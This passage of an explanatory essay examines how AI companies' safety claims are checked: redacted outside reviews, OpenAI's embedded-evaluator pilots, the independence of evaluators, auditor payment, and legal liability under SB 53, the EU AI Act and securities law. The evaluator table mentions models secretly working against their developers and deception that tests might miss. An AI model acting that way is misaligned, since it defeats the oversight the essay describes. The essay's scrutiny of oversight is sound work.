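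However, readers can't check most of METR's own reasoning. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic "redacted a majority of the evidence we found most informative". Anthropic said it was removing information that could help other developers move faster. METR's earlier *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, which covered the risks from AI agents used inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, states that the companies redacted nothing important to its conclusions apart from a few marked exceptions.

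The redactions soon became a political issue in Britain. Liam Byrne, who chairs the House of Commons committee on business and science, asked Anthropic for the full report. Pip White, Anthropic's head of UK and Ireland, refused on 4 December but accepted, in *METR’s Report on Artificial Intelligence Research and Development at Anthropic* (White, 2026), that the redactions make it "hard for others to verify METR's work". Byrne (2026) replied the same day, asking for a confidential copy by 11 December. Competitors would learn nothing from a copy that the committee kept secret, so the request tests Anthropic's explanation for the redactions, though Anthropic could still reasonably worry about leaks.

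### Four evaluators at OpenAI

In September, Altman had promised evaluators "employee-like access" at OpenAI too. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, published on 16 November, names four organizations. The details below come from Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026), Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*, and the passages of OpenAI's announcement quoted in Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (2026).

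| Evaluator | What it examines | An important limit |
|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research (six people, four months) | Whether models secretly work against their developers, and whether OpenAI would notice | It can publish what employees say only if OpenAI confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently |
| METR | Misbehavior in OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning, a kind of training that rewards a model for good results | The first phase covers only that run |
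| Transluce (six weeks) | Whether OpenAI's own tests detect deception and similar behavior | It can't publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally |
| Goodfire | The internal workings of models during training | It works mainly for OpenAI's own researchers |

OpenAI can ask Apollo to redact confidential information, but it can't request a redaction simply because a finding is unfavorable. Apollo and Transluce may tell readers how OpenAI's restrictions affected their conclusions. Transluce will also give its complete findings to a safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board, so at least one body above the company's management will see what is withheld from the public.

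This is much less than an employee can see, and Transluce itself wrote that its access is "not comparable" to an employee's. In NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), Sydney Von Arx, founder of the research group Nightingale, complained that only two of the four evaluators seemed free to talk to employees and that none could read Slack, the company's internal messaging system. OpenAI replied that no standards exist yet for embedded evaluations and that it expected to deepen these relationships. Mowshowitz was glad that OpenAI had started the program voluntarily, but concluded that the program did not meet Altman's pledge.

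In *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test*, Constantin (2026) reported in September that OpenAI also wants time to fix the problems evaluators find before the evaluators publish them. A delay protects the public when the problem is a security flaw that criminals could exploit, and Transluce's *Responsible Disclosure Policy* gives developers advance notice of such flaws. But if an evaluator finds only that a company's assurance was wrong, a delay mostly protects the company.

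### Guests and bank examiners

Amodei compared embedded evaluators to the supervisors who work inside some banks. Karpf objects that banks accept supervisors only because the government requires it and can impose enormous fines. Karpf expects the AI industry to capture its monitors if it faces no such threat. An AI company that dislikes an evaluator's questions can show the evaluator less or decline to renew the arrangement. OpenAI's pilots with Apollo and Transluce will end within months unless both sides agree to continue.

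Days before Amodei promised embedded evaluators, Ruberry (2026) reported in *Anthropic skirts UK safety review amid rising AI transparency concerns* that Anthropic had declined to submit its latest model to a leading British safety institute.

METR's critics also doubt its independence. Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, argues that METR is too small and too close to Anthropic, and that Anthropic can take away any authority it has. METR discloses that some of its staff have strong social ties to AI company employees, and that it works in a shared research center that hosts some of those employees. Gyges points out that an accountant who had lived with or dated the people under audit would normally have to step aside. Karpf adds that evaluators who have the same skills as Anthropic's engineers but earn a fifth as much will eventually apply for jobs there.

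METR's defenders have some good arguments. Few people understand how companies train the most advanced models, and many of them know each other, so a rule as strict as the one for accountants might leave hardly anyone to do the reviews. METR took no payment from Anthropic apart from free use of its models for the study, and it published a finding that made the company's August statement look incomplete. Its reviews can also lead to corrections. In May, METR (2026) published two versions of its review of an Anthropic risk report because it expected the company to revise the public text. OpenAI's rules for its evaluators include disclosure of conflicts of interest and cooling-off periods, which could slow the movement of staff that worries Karpf.

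These answers are more convincing about METR's honesty than about its position, because even an honest evaluator can study only what the company shows it. But evaluators don't need authority themselves if they inform people who have it. After METR's November report, some people in the field called for new regulation of AI systems that build better AI, according to NPR.

Amodei agrees with Karpf that the state should eventually require inspection. Amodei's *Policy on the AI Exponential* proposes compulsory testing by qualified third parties and government power to block dangerous models, much as aviation regulators can ground unsafe aircraft. But legal authority doesn't guarantee good inspection. When Silicon Valley Bank collapsed in 2023, it had 31 open warnings from its supervisors, about three times as many as similar banks had. The Federal Reserve's own review found that its supervisors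 had failed to make the bank fix the problems quickly enough.

### Who should choose and pay the inspector

Karpf's example of a captured inspector is Arthur Andersen, the accounting firm that approved the energy company Enron's books before Enron collapsed in 2001. In 2000, Enron paid Andersen about $25 million for auditing and $27 million for other services, so a strict audit could have cost Andersen far more than the audit fee. Congress responded by barring auditors from selling most kinds of consulting to companies they audit and by creating a public board to inspect them.

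The best evidence on how auditors should be paid comes from an experiment in the Indian state of Gujarat, which the economists Esther Duflo, Michael Greenstone, Rohini Pande and Nicholas Ryan published in 2013. Factories there had to hire private auditors to measure their pollution, and these auditors tended to report levels just below the legal limit when the true levels were higher. For about half of 473 factories, the researchers assigned auditors at random, paid them a fixed fee from a central fund, and sent other people to repeat some of the measurements. Auditors under the new system were about 80% less likely to report falsely that a factory met the limit, and the factories then reduced their pollution.

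The researchers changed several things at once, so their experiment can't show how much the payment alone mattered, but it does suggest that AI companies should pay into a common fund and let someone else assign the evaluators. Random assignment would be harder for AI evaluations than for smokestack inspections, because few organizations are qualified and each needs weeks to learn a company's systems. Repeating the measurements may be more practical. A second evaluator could reanalyze the evidence that Anthropic redacted from METR's report without publishing any of it.

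So far, funding is going the other way. In Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026), Anthropic and the consulting firm Accenture each say they expect to spend at least $1 billion over five years building up this kind of evaluation. Anthropic acknowledges that no settled system exists for funding independent evaluators. Spending on this scale would relieve the staff shortage that Gyges complains about, but Accenture also earns money by helping businesses adopt AI, so its position looks more like Andersen's than METR's does.

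### Real and symbolic safety offices

Companies also have internal inspectors, such as safety teams and ethics boards, and outsiders need a way to tell whether these groups matter. In *How Can We Know if You are Serious?*, Biddle, Nelson and Olugbade (2025) propose judging them by their power. An ethics office has power if it helps the organization cope with uncertainty, nobody else could easily do its work, and other departments depend on it so heavily that closing it would quickly disrupt them. An office with none of this power is only symbolic, even if its members are thoughtful and sincere.

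In March 2019, Google announced an outside council to advise it on AI ethics. The members were unpaid and were to meet four times a year to make recommendations, which Google's engineers could ignore. Google dissolved the council after nine days because of complaints about its membership, and continued its AI work.

Biddle and colleagues suggest that an investigator ask whether the office can refuse to approve a project, whether it has ever done so, and whether other departments follow its rules when a deadline is close. OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group, which only advises, isn't symbolic if the company's leaders usually listen, but to show that they do, OpenAI would have to point to releases that the group had delayed or changed. The end of the superalignment team is less ambiguous, because OpenAI kept releasing models without it.

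By the same test, METR has little power at Anthropic, because no release depends on its approval. It can still be a useful source of information. Biddle and colleagues also warn that an office with real power may have too few staff or apply its principles only when convenient.

They argue that a company that advertises its ethics takes on a duty to answer questions about them. If it won't answer, outsiders have some reason to suspect that its commitment is insincere, although there may be an innocent explanation. Anthropic's reply to Byrne is a mild case, since the company explained why it refused and admitted that refusing had a downside. Refusing to share the report even in confidence would be harder to excuse.

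### Laws on safety statements

Suppose outsiders would discover 20% of a company's broken promises without evaluators' help. Suppose also that evaluators see 40% of the relevant decisions, recognize 70% of the broken promises among them, and make 80% of those public. Evaluators would then expose about 22% of broken promises. The overall chance of discovery would rise to roughly 38%, though whether that deters the company depends on the penalty.

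California's SB 53, in force since 1 January 2026, requires developers of the largest models with annual revenue above $500 million to publish a safety framework and follow it. They face penalties for violating their own framework and for some false statements. They can still change the framework, but they must publish the new version and their reasons within 30 days of a significant change.

SB 53 also bars developers of the largest models from making a "materially false or misleading statement" about catastrophic risk from their models or how they manage it. The law defines a catastrophic risk as one that could contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. The ban covers warnings as well as assurances, so in principle a company could break it by inventing a danger to attract investors. It exempts statements that were made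 in good faith and were reasonable at the time. The law also protects safety staff who report serious dangers to the authorities.

Only California's attorney general can enforce these rules, and the maximum penalty is $1 million per violation. Anthropic earned about that much revenue every eight minutes in the third quarter of 2026.

New York's RAISE Act, due to take effect on 1 January 2027, is similar and also forbids false or misleading safety statements. The legislature approved penalties of up to $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones. Governor Kathy Hochul negotiated these down to $1 million and $3 million before signing the law.

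The European Union can impose much larger fines. Since August 2026, the European Commission has been able to fine a developer up to 3% of its worldwide annual revenue, or €15 million if that is more, for offenses that include giving regulators misleading information. If Anthropic's revenue stayed at its third-quarter rate for a year, the maximum fine would be about $2 billion. The EU's voluntary code of practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, gives companies a way to show that they meet their duties under the AI Act. Companies that sign its safety chapter agree to assess severe risks, normally with help from independent evaluators, and to report to the EU's AI Office. But much of this reporting goes to officials, so the public would have to trust them to read it critically.

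In the United States, the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) can act against any business that deceives its customers. It doesn't need to prove that a company lied deliberately, only that a claim was likely to mislead reasonable people about something that affects their choices. This standard applies easily to an advertisement calling a chatbot safe for children, but less easily to a forecast of extinction, which few people consider when they choose a chatbot. For a first offense, the FTC usually gets an order requiring the company to stop, and the company faces fines only if it disobeys.

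Anthropic took on a larger liability when it sold shares to the public in November. Investors who bought in the offering can sue over a materially false statement in the prospectus without proving that the company meant to mislead them. They can claim roughly the difference between what they paid and what the shares are worth when they sue. Anthropic raised $81 billion, so if the exposure of a false safety claim pushed the shares 10% below the offering price, the claims could reach about $8 billion. That is thousands of times SB 53's maximum penalty for a single violation, though most such suits settle for a small part of the losses. Investors have a harder time suing over later statements outside the prospectus, because they must show that the company knew the statements were false or was reckless.

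Securities law protects investors rather than the public. If a company lies about a danger to the public and its share price doesn't fall when the truth comes out, its shareholders have no loss they can claim.

### Complaints and their outcomes

In February 2026, a watchdog group called the Midas Project made an early accusation under SB 53, arguing that OpenAI had released a coding model, GPT-5.3-Codex, without safeguards that its own framework required for a model with a High cybersecurity rating. OpenAI answered that those safeguards were necessary only if the model could also act on its own for long periods. It conceded that the wording was ambiguous but said it was confident it had complied with the law. The attorney general's office would not say whether it was investigating.

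The earlier cases with known outcomes mostly involved small companies and specific claims. In 2024, Texas settled with Pieces Technologies, which had advertised an extremely low rate of serious errors for an AI system that summarizes hospital patients' records. The company denied wrongdoing and paid no fine, but agreed to explain its accuracy figures. That year the FTC also accused Evolv, which sells AI-powered security scanners, of exaggerating how well they detect weapons. The settlement required Evolv to let some schools cancel their contracts. The investment adviser Delphia paid $225,000 after the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) found that it had claimed to use AI in ways it didn't.

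At least one much larger company has paid more over its safety assurances. After a 737 MAX crashed in 2018, Boeing told the public that the plane was as safe as any that had ever flown, although it already knew of a safety problem with the plane's flight-control software. A second 737 MAX crashed within months. In 2022 Boeing paid $200 million to settle the SEC's charge that it had misled investors, without admitting or denying the findings. The case was easier to prove than most disputes about AI would be, because investigators could compare Boeing's statement with what its own engineers had found.

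### More truthful or only vaguer?

A company can avoid liability for false statements by telling the truth, but American securities law also makes it fairly safe to be vague or say nothing. Investors sued Goldman Sachs over statements such as its claim that integrity was at the heart of its business. A federal appeals court ended their class action in 2023, largely because the statements were too general to have affected the share price. In 2024 the Supreme Court decided that a company breaks the main antifraud rule by saying something false or half-true, but not by pure silence.

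The courts also treat sincere opinions leniently. Under a 2015 Supreme Court decision, an opinion isn't false merely because it turns out to be wrong, but it can mislead if the speaker leaves out facts that undermine it. OpenAI's judgment that Astra's safeguards were sufficient is an opinion, so if the company believed it, investors couldn't win just by pointing to a later disaster. They would have to show that OpenAI had hidden test results that made its confidence unreasonable.

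Research on financial reporting supports both predictions. In 1994 the accounting researcher Douglas Skinner found that companies volunteered very bad earnings news early about 25% of the time, compared with less than 10% for other results, and argued that they did so partly to avoid being sued for hiding it. But in 2009 Jonathan Rogers and Andrew Van Buskirk found that companies provided less information after shareholders sued them over their disclosures. Companies that fear a lawsuit may therefore reveal a problem that is about to become public anyway, but make fewer statements that anyone could challenge once they have been sued.

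AI companies have more freedom to stay quiet, because there is no set reporting date when the truth about a catastrophic risk must come out. Laws can make companies more truthful if they require disclosure of specific facts, such as which tests a company ran and what incidents occurred, and punish lies about those facts. SB 53 partly does this. Developers must publish a report with each new frontier model, and the larger ones must include summaries of their risk assessments and describe how much outside evaluators were involved. But these developers write their own frameworks, so a company that fears being sued over a precise promise can replace it with a vague one. After the Midas Project's complaint, OpenAI had as much reason to narrow its rule as to clarify it.

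### What each device checks and costs

Embedded evaluators can examine evidence that no regulator in California sees, but only with the company's permission. A company can withdraw that permission but can't end its legal duties, though prosecutors and investors often have only its published statements to work with. Inspection and legal liability therefore make up for each other's weaknesses, and a false statement becomes riskier for the company when an evaluator has seen the unpublished evidence.

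| Device | What it checks | Who can end or weaken it | What a breach costs the company |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safety framework with no law behind it | Only what the company chooses to publish | The company | Reputation |
| Embedded evaluators | The models and records the company shows them | The company | Bad publicity, if the evaluators can describe the breach |
| Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust | The conduct of the directors it chooses | The founders and employees together | Directors may lose their seats |
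| A $2 billion deposit, which no leading company has made | Any promise precise enough for a panel to judge | Nobody until the term ends, if the contract is well written | The deposit |
| SB 53 | Statements about catastrophic risk, and whether large developers follow their frameworks | Lawmakers, although companies can rewrite the frameworks | Up to $1 million per violation |
| EU AI Act and its code of practice | How companies manage severe risks, and what they tell regulators | EU lawmakers, although companies can leave the code | Up to 3% of worldwide revenue, or €15 million if that is more |
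| US consumer-protection law | Claims that affect customers' choices | Congress, or an FTC that decides not to act | Usually an order at first, then fines |
| US securities law | Statements that matter to investors | Congress and the courts | Part or all of the investors' losses, and SEC penalties |
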